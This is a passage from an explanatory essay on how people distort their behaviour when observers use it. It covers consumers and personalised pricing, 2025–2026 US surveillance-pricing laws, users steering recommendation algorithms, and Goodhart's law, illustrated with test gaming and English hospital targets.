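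Shoppers mostly delete purchases rather than refusals, so a shop that took the surviving data at face value would underestimate how much they would pay. A cleverer shop would notice this pattern and treat a deletion as a sign that the shopper was keen to buy. Porat's algorithm followed a fixed rule, so the experiment can't show how much a right to delete would help shoppers against a seller that reasons this way.

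The rights also did not clearly make people choose more naively. In the second round, 25 and 26 per cent of the two groups bought the card, compared with 25 per cent of those who had only the warning. The rights removed only part of the reason to refuse, because deleting a purchase keeps the price the same, while refusing still lowers it. People who withheld their data did buy more often, but they had chosen to withhold it, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

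### What shoppers fail to see

People need to guess how an observer will interpret their choices to distort them usefully. Inácio Bó, Li Chen and Rustamdjan Hakimov tested this in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2024), in which participants' answers to a survey determined the price they paid. Participants distorted their answers, and did so more successfully when the survey's subject was close to the product, probably because they could better guess which answers would make them look less willing to pay. A seller who wants undistorted data therefore has a reason to use information whose connection to the price is hard to guess.

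Shoppers can also hide their tastes by searching less carefully. Adrian Hillenbrand and Svenja Hippel studied this with a model and an experiment in *Strategic Inattention in Product Search*. A shopper who filters a travel site until she finds exactly the hotel she wants has shown the seller how much she wants it. If the seller can change the price on the spot, she may do better to search loosely and accept a hotel that suits her less. The seller then learns less about her tastes, and she benefits less from a search tool meant to find her a good match.

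There is good evidence on the other side that many buyers don't look ahead. In Porat's experiment, nobody held back measurably until they had watched the price move, even when they had read and understood a warning. The groups with control over their data also left a lot of damaging evidence in place. They bought the card in about 40 per cent of the rounds in which they had a choice about their data, yet they let the algorithm use about 80 per cent of their decisions. Even if everyone who refused the card shared that decision, about half of the purchases must have stayed on record. (Some were in the final round, when it no longer mattered.)

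Learning is harder in real shops than in the experiment, where the price of one product moved by exactly $1 about a minute after each decision. An online shopper may buy the same thing again months later, when demand has also changed the price, and the seller may have used her browsing as well as her purchases. Porat warns that, for these reasons, laboratory behaviour may not carry over. Most people currently probably shop naively most of the time, and Taylor, Acquisti and Varian all found tracking most profitable when shoppers are naive.

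### Bans and warnings

American lawmakers have been more worried about personalised pricing than economists' models of sophisticated buyers might suggest they should be. They call it surveillance pricing, which means using personal data, such as purchase history, location or browsing, to charge people different prices for the same thing.

Since November 2025, New York State has required businesses that use personal data to set individual prices to tell customers that an algorithm did so. The National Retail Federation sued to stop the law, but a federal judge let it go ahead, according to *Νέος νόμος στη Νέα Υόρκη για την γνωστοποίηση της εξατομικευμένης τιμολόγησης*, the Greek news site Liberal.gr's summary of American reporting. Uber now shows the notice but insists that its prices depend only on location and demand.

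Three other states passed bans in 2026. Maryland's ban, from 28 April, covers food retailers and delivery services, and Connecticut's, which the governor signed on 4 June, covers retail sellers and delivery services, according to Mondaq's *The Price Isn't Right* (2026). New Jersey's governor signed one on 23 July, as ABC7 New York reported in *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026). The New Jersey law applies to groceries and other necessities but allows loyalty programmes and discounts, according to WBJB's *Governor Sherrill Signs the Fair Price Protection Act* (2026).

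In early June, New York's legislature passed a much broader ban that covers most businesses, with fines of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to act on it (IBTimes UK, *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More*, 2026) and had not signed it by late November.

New York City's council voted 44 to 5 on 12 November for its own ban on surveillance pricing. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who supports the ban, then had 30 days to sign it. If he did nothing, it would still become law, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. It would take effect a year later.

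California's attempt failed because the Assembly didn't approve the Senate's amendments by midnight on 31 August, the last day of the session. The Assembly had passed the bill in May by 42 votes to 21, and the Senate passed the amended version by 22 to 14 on that last day, according to LegiScan's record, *CA AB2564* (2026). Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* describes the failure as a missed deadline, but the campaign group Consumer Watchdog says in *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies* that the Assembly declined to hold the vote.

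According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz in *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), the city's ban exempts discounts based only on what a customer has bought from the same business, provided the business doesn't combine this with other personal data. The ban would stop a shop from pricing on the kind of score Bonatti and Cisternas describe, which follows a person from firm to firm, but it may allow something close to the bakery's strategy. A bakery could charge everyone $10 and send a $5 coupon to customers who bought nothing last week, and customers would have the same reason as before to refuse a cake they wanted.

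New York State's bill comes closer to removing that reason in one common case. It would allow coupons for things a family often buys, but not discounts to persuade a shopper to buy an item already in her online basket, according to WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive* (2026). Shoppers who have learned to abandon a full basket and wait for an offer would no longer gain by doing so.

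Disclosure alone is harder to judge. Porat's warning made people more strategic, but only after they had seen prices respond, and it told them which behaviour mattered. New York's notice tells shoppers only that an algorithm used their data, so they know they have a score but not what it is. Liberty Street Economics warns that this combination could leave them worse off. New York City's law goes further by letting customers ask what personal data a business considered in setting a price, and how. The answers could help people spot a bad offer, but they could also show people what to distort, and a seller would then learn less from the same data.

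### How common it is

Nobody outside the companies knows how common this pricing is. Porat calls personalized pricing the predominant practice in many online markets. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst interviewed for Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), thinks it isn't widespread among mainstream retailers, though it is becoming more common. He also points out that shoppers can't see what other people's browsers show. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an inquiry into the pricing of several airlines, ride-hailing firms and retailers, which may produce better evidence.

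The best-known investigation shows how hard it is to tell. In 2025, Consumer Reports and two other groups had nearly 400 volunteers check the prices of identical groceries from the same stores at the same time on the delivery service Instacart. IBTimes UK reports that 74 per cent of the items had at least two prices, and some prices differed by as much as 23 per cent. Instacart replied that it had been testing prices at random, without using personal data, and ended the tests that December.

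Both explanations fit the volunteers' results, because random tests would also give different people different prices. To find out whether purchases affect prices, investigators would need to set up matching accounts, use half to buy readily and half to hold out for discounts, and compare what the seller charges each half for the same item.

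## Shaping what a recommendation system learns

Shoppers hide their tastes from sellers who would use that information to raise prices. A streaming service has less reason to act against its users, since it does better when they find things they like. Users still distort their choices, because they want to teach the service something it would not learn if they chose naively. Researchers who study recommendation algorithms call this strategization.

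*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models the interaction between a platform and one user as a repeated game. The platform first fixes its algorithm, including the list of user types the algorithm can recognise. In each round, the algorithm recommends an item, the user responds, and the algorithm updates its estimate of her type.

A naive user responds to each item $z$ with the behaviour $b$ that gives her the most value, $U(z,b)$, from that item alone. A strategic user considers the whole sequence. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, simplify the model for an experiment, and their strategic user maximises

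$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(z_1,b_1)+U(z_2,b_2)+\dots+U(z_T,b_T)\right],$$

where each recommendation depends on her earlier responses in whatever way she believes the algorithm works. If $T$ is 1, she has nothing later to influence and behaves naively.

Two people with the same tastes will behave differently if they have different theories about the algorithm. Someone who thinks a video app measures viewing time may cut short a cat video she is enjoying, to avoid a feed full of cats. Another viewer, who thinks the app counts only "likes", can watch to the end as long as she doesn't press "like".

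### A horror fan who avoids comedies

In an example from the 2023 paper, a platform offers horror films and comedies but recognises only three types of user: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedies, and those who click on anything. Suppose a user enjoys 8 in 10 horror films and 2 in 10 comedies.

If she clicks on everything she likes, her first click on a comedy rules out the horror-only type. The algorithm classifies her as someone who will click on anything and splits her feed evenly. Out of 1,000 recommendations, she clicks on 400 horror films and 100 comedies.

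If she ignores every comedy, the algorithm treats her as someone who likes only horror. About 990 of her 1,000 recommendations are then horror films, and the other 10 are comedies that it still recommends at random. She clicks on 792 horror films and passes up about 2 comedies that she would have enjoyed.

The platform earns money from clicks, so it gains from her distortion too. The algorithm misclassifies her either way, because none of its three types fits her, but mistaking her for a horror fan leads to a much better feed. Cen and colleagues prove that when a platform wants exactly what its user wants and keeps its algorithm fixed, it never does worse with a strategic user than with a naive one. The bakery and the employer in the earlier examples did not gain, because their customers and workers were protecting themselves against the businesses modelling them.

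### Why the data don't carry over to another algorithm

The platform's gain lasts only while the algorithm stays the same. Suppose the platform considers showing every user an even mix of horror and comedy. The user's record shows she clicks on 80 per cent of horror films and no comedies, so the platform predicts 400 clicks per 1,000 recommendations. But under the new system her clicks would no longer affect her feed, so she would start clicking on the comedies she likes, and the true figure would be 500. Collecting more data under the old algorithm would only make the platform more confident in the wrong prediction.

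An error like this can reverse a decision. Cen and colleagues construct a case in which a platform considers showing less toxic content. Its data imply that it would lose clicks, but it would gain them, because users would turn to content they had been avoiding. They also prove that the prediction can be badly wrong even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the platform can model nearly any pattern of behaviour, because a tiny change in the algorithm can make a user switch strategies. If users were naive, the same platform could predict the results of a change as precisely as it liked. These proofs establish that large errors are possible, but not how common they are.

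Live tests can mislead as well. If users click "like" more often under a new algorithm, the platform will probably conclude that they prefer it. Cen and colleagues point out that users may like its suggestions less and be clicking more to steer it towards better ones.

Recognising more types of user can reduce this distortion or make it worse, depending on which types the platform adds. If it added a type that mostly likes horror but enjoys a few comedies, the user in the example could click on whatever she liked. Without that type, she depends on the algorithm mistaking her for a pure horror fan. If the platform instead adds a type that matches her distorted clicks more closely but gets a worse feed, those clicks will no longer pass her off as a pure horror fan. She may then have to distort her choices further, and the platform can end up with fewer clicks than before.

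Platforms can also look for a signal that users don't know about, such as how long they pause over a post. This works until users find out and change how they scroll. Cen and colleagues recommend reducing what people gain from distorting their behaviour, by letting them choose between several feeds and tell the platform directly what they want. They add that removing the incentive to distort is not enough, because an algorithm that recommended only videos everyone dislikes would also remove it.

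### The music player

To test whether people behave this way, Cen and colleagues built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extremely unusual ways. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random from a bank of 196 and ignored what the listener did, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the music.

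The experiment independently varied what participants were told about the study's purpose and about the algorithm. Half of the participants learned at the start that the player would use their behaviour to recommend music to them at the end. The other half learned only that the study was about what music people in general like. Everyone then did a warm-up session, behaving as they would on Spotify or a similar service. Before the second session, a third learned that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, a third that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and a third learned nothing new.

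People who thought the algorithm was tracking likes and dislikes used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who thought it was tracking listening time. The table shows the average effect of each message.

| Behaviour | "Likes matter more" (against no information) | "Listening time matters more" (against no information) | Recommendations will follow (against none) |
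|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | no clear effect | no clear effect | +3.0 |
| Other clicks, such as pausing | no clear effect | no clear effect | +6.9 |
| Spread of listening times (log scale) | −0.2 (p = 0.06) | +0.2 (p = 0.06) | −0.3 |

The results for listening time are weak. People who want to teach an algorithm that tracks listening time should stay longer on songs they like and leave the others sooner, which would widen the spread of their listening times. The spread widened when people thought the algorithm was tracking listening time, but chance could explain the difference. The spread narrowed among people who expected recommendations, and they also spent less time on each song, perhaps because they were hurrying to give more feedback.

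If people adapt to what the algorithm tracks in order to improve their own recommendations, the message about tracking should matter most to those who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that it did, which is a more serious puzzle. They suggest that participants brought habits from real music services, and so used the like button whenever they wanted to be understood. But people who expected no recommendations may also have been trying to help the researchers by using whichever signal the algorithm was supposed to read. The gap between 11.7 and 6.4 therefore shows that people respond to what they think an observer is measuring. The extra 3.6 likes and dislikes are better evidence that they do so to influence their later recommendations.

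Cen and colleagues argue that a wish to please the experimenter cannot explain the results. Each person heard only one version of what would happen at the end, so it was hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. People also changed behaviour that nobody had mentioned to them. Those who heard about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, and those who expected recommendations made more use of the other controls. (A further argument, that people who heard about likes changed how long they listened, relies on one of the results that could have been chance.)

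Differences between participants also suggest strategy. The prospect of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes among people who used music services more than once a week, compared with 1.5 among everyone else. People who listen to more music have more to gain from good recommendations. Age mattered less than the researchers had expected. People under 35 responded mainly by skipping quickly, and older people mainly by using the buttons.

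The experiment doesn't show how far anyone misrepresented their tastes. Pressing "like" takes almost no effort, and someone who presses it more often may simply be giving more honest feedback. Skipping a song quickly is closer to a real sacrifice, but nobody measured which songs people would have enjoyed hearing to the end. It is also unknown whether any of this got them better recommendations.

### What people say they do at home

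After the music, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. They had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47 per cent as clearly describing strategic behaviour, 28 per cent as describing none and 25 per cent as unclear. The 47 per cent is only a rough guide, because the figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

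One participant gave a thumbs-up during the experiment to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted to hear more punk. Others withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked because it was the only song they wanted to hear by that artist. One kept many YouTube accounts so that links from a friend would not affect their recommendations, and others used private browsing to look at things without affecting theirs. One left videos they disliked playing in an empty room so that YouTube could not work out their tastes.

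Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata surveyed 100 American TikTok users for *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023) and found that nearly 60 per cent tried to influence their future feeds. About 30 per cent said they would watch different things if TikTok had a private mode that didn't record their viewing. Some wanted to hide embarrassing interests, which may have nothing to do with recommendations, but others wanted to watch things without filling their feeds with similar videos.

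Both surveys used people who do paid tasks online, who may think about algorithms more than most people do. Nobody has yet measured on a real platform how much people change what they watch to shape their recommendations. That would be hard because a platform can't easily tell whether someone skipped a video out of dislike or to manage her feed.

### Acting more like your group than you are

Haupt and colleagues also asked their respondents what they would watch to make TikTok show them more sport, or less make-up. More than half explained their choices in terms of which videos are traditionally for men and which for women. If people choose videos this way, the algorithm may learn a stereotype of them.

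Their model explains why this can happen even when a platform's goals match its users' exactly. The platform watches each newcomer for a trial period, assumes her choices reflect her true preferences, and then settles on one kind of video for her. Their example has three kinds: mainstream videos that nearly everyone likes, videos that appeal only to a majority of users, and videos that appeal only to a minority.

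Suppose a minority user enjoys 90 per cent of mainstream videos and 90 per cent of minority ones, but none of the majority ones. She will get minority videos in future if she watches at least one during the trial, or if she watches nothing. If she watches only mainstream videos, the platform will classify her as a majority user and send her majority videos, which she never enjoys.

The trial is very short, with an average of one video per user, equally likely to be of any kind. The period after it counts for twice as much. If each video she enjoys is worth 1, watching mainstream videos naively is worth 0.3 to her on average. But it creates a 19 per cent chance that she will watch a mainstream video and no minority one. She would then lose 1.8 from the platform's mistake, so her expected loss is about 0.35. She therefore does better to avoid mainstream videos, although she likes them just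 as much as the minority ones.

(These figures correct some slips in the published formulas. The published example also has minority users watching minority videos that they don't enjoy. That would be worthwhile if they had to watch one in order to get more, but under this rule someone who has watched nothing else gets them anyway.)

The platform could avoid the problem by showing everyone mainstream videos. In this example, the minority would be just as happy and the majority almost as happy. Trying to personalise the feed gives minority users a reason to avoid something that both groups enjoy.

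Their caution also hurts other members of the minority. If minority users all avoid mainstream videos, the platform learns that anyone who watches those videos belongs to the majority. A minority user who watches one is then more likely to get the wrong feed. Haupt and colleagues prove that, when there are only two types of user, a user is at least as well off if others of her type choose naively as if they choose strategically.

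One proposal is for platforms to promise to ignore what people do with mainstream videos, as if a private mode switched on automatically. Minority users could then watch these videos without affecting their recommendations, but the platform would have less evidence for choosing what to recommend later. Another proposal is for the platform to assume that minorities are larger than they appear in its data. This would make minority users less likely to get the wrong feed, but majority users more likely to.

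### Paying to turn down a temptation

The horror fan's clicks reflected what she enjoyed, but steering an algorithm is harder for someone who struggles to stop once she has started, as users do in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks what it takes for such a person to get what she wants from an algorithm that tries to keep her listening.

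One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She can decide whether to start listening to something, but not how long she keeps listening. Suppose a calm recommendation is worth 10 to her and a recommendation of the singer is worth 8. She listens to the singer for longer, so if she accepts whatever the algorithm offers, it will keep recommending the singer.

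To get calm music, she has to refuse the singer, which costs her 8 the first time. After that she gets 10 from each recommendation instead of 8, so she needs four more to recover the cost. She will refuse only if she looks more than five recommendations ahead, counting the one she turns down. In general, if the better content is worth $r_b$ and the tempting content $r_a$, she has to look further ahead than

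$$\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

recommendations. If the singer were worth 9, she would have to look more than ten ahead. A less patient listener accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm has no reason to offer anything else. (This formula applies when so many other people want the singer that the algorithm recommends her by default.)

Shirali finds that the listener can get her way more easily if the platform lets her show what she wants with a small amount of effort. Suppose it takes her 0.5 units of effort to press a button showing that she doesn't want the singer, and the singer holds her attention for twice as long as calm music does. She can now accept the singer almost half the time and still persuade the algorithm to stop recommending the singer. She loses about 4.5 instead of 8 by sending the message, so she needs to look only a little over three recommendations ahead. The button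 is informative because people who do want the singer have no reason to press it.

In this model the user and the platform want different things, so the platform gets less listening time from a user who behaves strategically. A platform that cares only about how long people listen may therefore not want to provide the button. The model also assumes that users know how much each kind of music is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves, so real people could find steering harder than these figures suggest.

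### Rating things for other people's benefit

Many recommendation systems predict what one person will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes, a method called collaborative filtering. One user's clicks can therefore change what strangers see. Some readers on TikTok have used this to organise campaigns for authors from marginalised groups, asking people to interact with books that the organisers believe the algorithm suppresses. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) studies when such campaigns work.

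In the model, the platform can't learn everything about everyone, so it keeps only the strongest patterns from its table of ratings. A pattern's strength is its singular value, a standard quantity in matrix algebra. If $n$ people each give the same book a rating of 1 and rate nothing else, that pattern has a strength of $\sqrt{n}$.

Suppose 100 readers like a popular book and 9 others like a niche one. The two patterns have strengths of 10 and 3. If the platform keeps only patterns stronger than 4, it loses all information about the niche book and recommends the popular one to everybody, including the 9 readers who don't want it.

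Now suppose that 25 fans of the popular book also give the niche book a rating of 0.8. This raises the strength of the weaker pattern to about 4.5, so the platform keeps it. The 9 niche readers get the book they want, and the 25 fans still get the popular book, because they rated it higher. If the fans had given the niche book more than 1, the platform would have classed them as niche readers and recommended the wrong book to them. Members of a campaign therefore have to exaggerate enough that the platform keeps the weaker pattern, but not so much that they spoil their own recommendations.

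Participants usually see these campaigns as protests against a platform, but in the model the platform can benefit from them. Its recommendations improve, and if it earns money from activity, it also gains from the extra ratings. As with the horror fan, distorted data produce better recommendations than honest data would have, because the platform's model was too coarse to make good use of the truth.

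Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a site where readers list and review books. They trained a recommendation model on the real records, then on versions in which many readers had added niche books to their lists. The altered data greatly improved recommendations for the readers who wanted those books and barely changed the model's overall accuracy. But the simulated campaign included 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, a far larger share than the organisers of a real campaign could expect to recruit.

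Smaller efforts of this kind seem fairly common. In a survey of 100 people who use such platforms, 32 said they had interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. The same method can also do harm, since a coordinated group or a network of automated accounts could use negative ratings to change what strangers see.

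## Goodhart effects: how a measure loses information once it is used

If a reading site collected ratings and did nothing with them, nobody would gain by exaggerating. Once the ratings decide what people see, some readers exaggerate, and a high rating becomes weaker evidence that somebody liked the book. This is a Goodhart effect, in which a measure loses information once decisions depend on it. It also affects school tests, crime figures and hospital waiting times.

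### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

In the 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the quantity of money, relying on statistical links between money and the rest of the economy. Money can be counted in several ways, depending on which deposits are included, and each central bank targeted one of these measures. In an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Charles Goodhart, who was an economist at the Bank of England, recalls that the turmoil of 1973 and 1974 might have weakened any of these links, but that the worst breakdowns seemed to involve the chosen targets. He therefore joked at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

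Later evidence fits the joke. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes a 1985 study by Andersen of several developed economies. In each country, the targeted measure of money had a different relationship to the economy than the untargeted measures did. This could happen, for example, if a central bank limits one type of deposit and banks offer customers a similar account that the limit doesn't cover.

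The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase. Goodhart's own remark concerns a relationship between two quantities, such as money and inflation. That relationship could break down even if a central bank counted every deposit correctly.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented in 1974. Campbell's two "pessimistic laws" are that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it is supposed to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably stated the idea before Goodhart.

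One of Campbell's examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that the police solve. Some American police departments under pressure to raise it put off recording complaints until they had solved them, which corrupted the number. They also rewarded burglars for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which corrupted the justice system as well, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by admitting to more crimes. Skolnick, the sociologist who reported this, believed that many of the confessions were false.

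Robert Lucas's critique, also from 1976, challenged the way economists forecast the effects of a new policy. They used relationships estimated from past data, but Lucas argued that these relationships depend on people's decisions, which change when the policy changes. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms may come to expect higher prices and set wages accordingly, and the jobs may not appear.

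Goodhart's remark doesn't explain why the regularity collapses. Campbell blames pressure on the people who produce the number, and adds that the activity it measures suffers too. Lucas's critique applies even if nobody tampers with a number or knows they are being measured. The workers who ask for higher wages aren't trying to mislead the government.

Strategic distortion is closest to what Campbell described, but Lucas's critique also applies, because a subject's choices depend on the observer's rule. For the horror fan who avoids comedies, for example, clicks under one algorithm are a poor guide to clicks under another.

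### Measures that fail without any gaming

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways relying on a measure can go wrong, only one of which involves a subject who acts strategically. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the simplest with a basketball team that picks players by height alone, and the example can be extended to the other three.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure is only loosely related to the goal. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest applicants won't be the best players, because skill depends only loosely on height. In extremal Goodhart, a link that holds among ordinary people fails at the extremes. A man almost nine feet tall might be too unwell to play. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal go together, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal, as when a coach notices that good players own a lot of trainers and buys more trainers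 for the bad ones. In adversarial Goodhart, the applicants find out that the coach is choosing by height and put lifts in their shoes.

The regressional kind is the easiest to correct. Suppose the coach holds a trial in which half of the variation in scores comes from skill and half from luck. A player who scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average, so the coach can correct for luck by halving each player's distance from the average.

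Relying on a measure can still do severe damage when nobody games it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure higher eventually stops helping the goal, from a strong one, under which it eventually harms the goal. Very large errors make these failures more likely, because the highest scores may then reflect error more than merit.

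A measure's failure is therefore not evidence of manipulation. To detect shoe lifts, the coach would have to vary the incentive to wear them, for instance by measuring a random half of the applicants before announcing that height matters.

### How differences in gaming ability muddle a measure

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses the adversarial kind. Its model can describe a university that uses a test to judge applicants. Each student has a natural score, $n$, which she would get if nothing depended on the test. She also has a gaming ability, $g$, which is high if she can easily raise her score without getting any better at the subject. She might have a tutor who knows the examiners' habits, or be more willing to cheat.

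In a simple version of the model, her actual score is

$$a = n + S\,k\,g.$$

Here $S$, the stakes, is how much a student gains for each point the university adds to its estimate of her natural score, and $k$, the weight, is how many points it adds for each extra point she scores. The formula follows if she gives up $d^2/(2g)$ to raise her score by $d$ points. She then gives up $d/g$ for the next point and gains $Sk$ from it, so she stops at $d = Skg$.

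Suppose that natural score and gaming ability are unrelated and that each has a variance of 1. Natural scores then contribute 1 to the variance of actual scores, and gaming contributes $S^2k^2$. The university's best weight is the share that comes from natural scores:

$$k = \frac{1}{1+S^2k^2}.$$

The coffee shop had to solve the same equation when its customers' stakes differed. The table shows what happens as everyone's stakes rise.

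| Stakes, $S$ | Best weight, $k$ | Points added per unit of gaming ability, $Sk$ | Share of variance from natural scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 20% |

When the stakes rise from 2 to 10, gaming only doubles, because the university relies less on the test. But natural scores then account for only a fifth of the variation. The university is correcting for noise, like the coach who allows for luck, but here the students create the noise themselves, and they create more of it when the university relies more on the test.

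The university may struggle to find the best weight. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik describe an observer that fits its rule to data from before anyone had a reason to game it, sees behaviour change, and fits the rule again. If the university did this with stakes of 2, its weight would go from 1 to 0.2, then 0.86, 0.25 and 0.80, slowly approaching 0.5. With stakes of 10, the weight would end up swinging indefinitely between about 0.99 and 0.01. The university would then rely almost completely on the scores when they contained almost no information, and ignore them when they were almost perfect.

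Gaming does harm because students game unequally, so a weak student who is good at it can get the same score as a stronger one who isn't. If all students gamed equally, the university could subtract the extra points, just as the coffee shop added back the missing 2 ounces.

How informative scores are also depends on whether good students are good at gaming. Frankel and Kartik expect that this is often true of school tests, since richer families can pay for both better schooling and more test preparation. They suggest the opposite for online reviews, because a seller who buys fake praise may also cut corners on the product. In the middle row of the table, scores explain half of the variation in natural scores. With the same amount of gaming, that share would rise to three quarters if the correlation between natural score and gaming ability were 0.5, and fall to one quarter if it were −0.5.

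As the stakes of a test rise, its scores reveal less about natural ability and more about the ability to game the test. An employer looking for people who are good at preparing for tests might therefore prefer a high-stakes test.

### When more observers use the same data

Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to more observers can make the data less informative for those who already had them. Suppose only one bank uses a credit record, its borrowers' stakes are 2, and the record explains half of the variation in what the bank wants to know. If four other firms start using the record, and each matters as much to the borrowers as the bank does, the stakes rise to 10 and the record explains only a fifth of the variation. One new firm alone would reduce the share from 50 to about 34 per cent.

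Each newcomer has a reason to buy the record because they learn something from it, but none of them pays for the bank's loss. Economists call such a side effect an externality. Similarly, a data broker that sells a shopper's score to many shops could make the score less useful to its first client.

Campbell noticed a similar pattern in Chicago, where people trusted the census figures and suspected the vote counts, even though the city took elaborate precautions to keep its elections honest and hardly any to protect the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, whereas until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

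### Paying for scores and placements

Campbell collected several cases in which people gamed a measure of their work. In Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school, and the contractors' pay depended on how much each child's test score rose. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that test.

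When managers at an American employment office judged staff by how many cases they handled, staff hurried through interviews that did little good. When managers judged them by how many people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Similarly, Soviet factories made their largest nails when planners measured output by weight and their smallest when planners counted the nails.

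Campbell called this evidence "predominantly anecdotal". It shows that people game measures in many settings, but not how often they do so or how much they distort the figures.

### Hospital and ambulance targets in England

From 2001 the English health service published an annual rating of zero to three stars for its hospitals, and it later extended the ratings to ambulance services and other organisations. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, mostly for waiting times. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that 12 hospitals got no stars in the first year, and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

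Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, cite official figures showing that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. In 2004–05, the official figures put the share seen within four hours at 96 per cent, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said that they had been.

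Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" some of their times to get them under the limit. Recorded times should tail off gradually, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes. The services also had some freedom to decide which emergencies were life-threatening, and the share they classified that way ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

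Some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. Others cancelled operations and brought in extra staff for the weeks when inspectors measured their performance. Another target required hospitals to give emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, so some put trolleys in the hallways and called them beds.

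A hospital could also meet a target honestly and still do harm. One major hospital shortened the wait for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its records show that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number is probably higher. The figures for new patients may have been accurate, in which case the target distorted care (Campbell's second law) without corrupting the measure (his first).

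Surgeons can lower their death rates by choosing lower-risk patients. If a surgeon performs 100 heart operations a year and 2 patients normally die, one more death raises the rate by half. Bevan and Hood report anecdotal evidence that publishing death rates makes surgeons reluctant to operate on the riskiest patients, who may have the most to gain.

In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations gamed their figures. Nobody checked systematically, so the true range is unknown. But if this estimate is roughly right, the government faced the problem Frankel and Kartik describe. If every ambulance service had under-reported its times by a minute, the government could have added the minute back. Because some did and most didn't, an honest service could look worse than a slower one that altered its records.

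### Targets that improved the service

Frankel and Kartik assume that gaming produces nothing of value, but people under pressure to improve a number sometimes do so by working better. The surveys of emergency patients suggest this happened in England. The share who said they had been seen within four hours rose from 69 per cent in 2002–03 to 77 per cent two years later, and hospitals couldn't edit patients' answers.

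Comparisons within the United Kingdom also suggest that the targets helped. By March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10 per cent of those waiting in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which published star ratings. Auditors who spot-checked 41 English organisations found deliberate misreporting at three, which seems too little to explain such a large difference. But England also increased its health spending, so the difference can't be due to the ratings alone.

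All four countries adopted the eight-minute ambulance target, but only England attached star ratings to it, and only England met it. When Wales fell short, its government lowered the target from 75 per cent to 65 and then to 60. In England, the number of ambulance services meeting the target rose from 3 in 2000–01 to 26 out of 31 in 2004–05. The slowest service in 2000–01 reached 42 per cent of life-threatening emergencies in time, and the slowest in 2004–05 reached 68 per cent. Altering times that were just over eight minutes probably can't account for all of this improvement, though reclassifying calls may have contributed.

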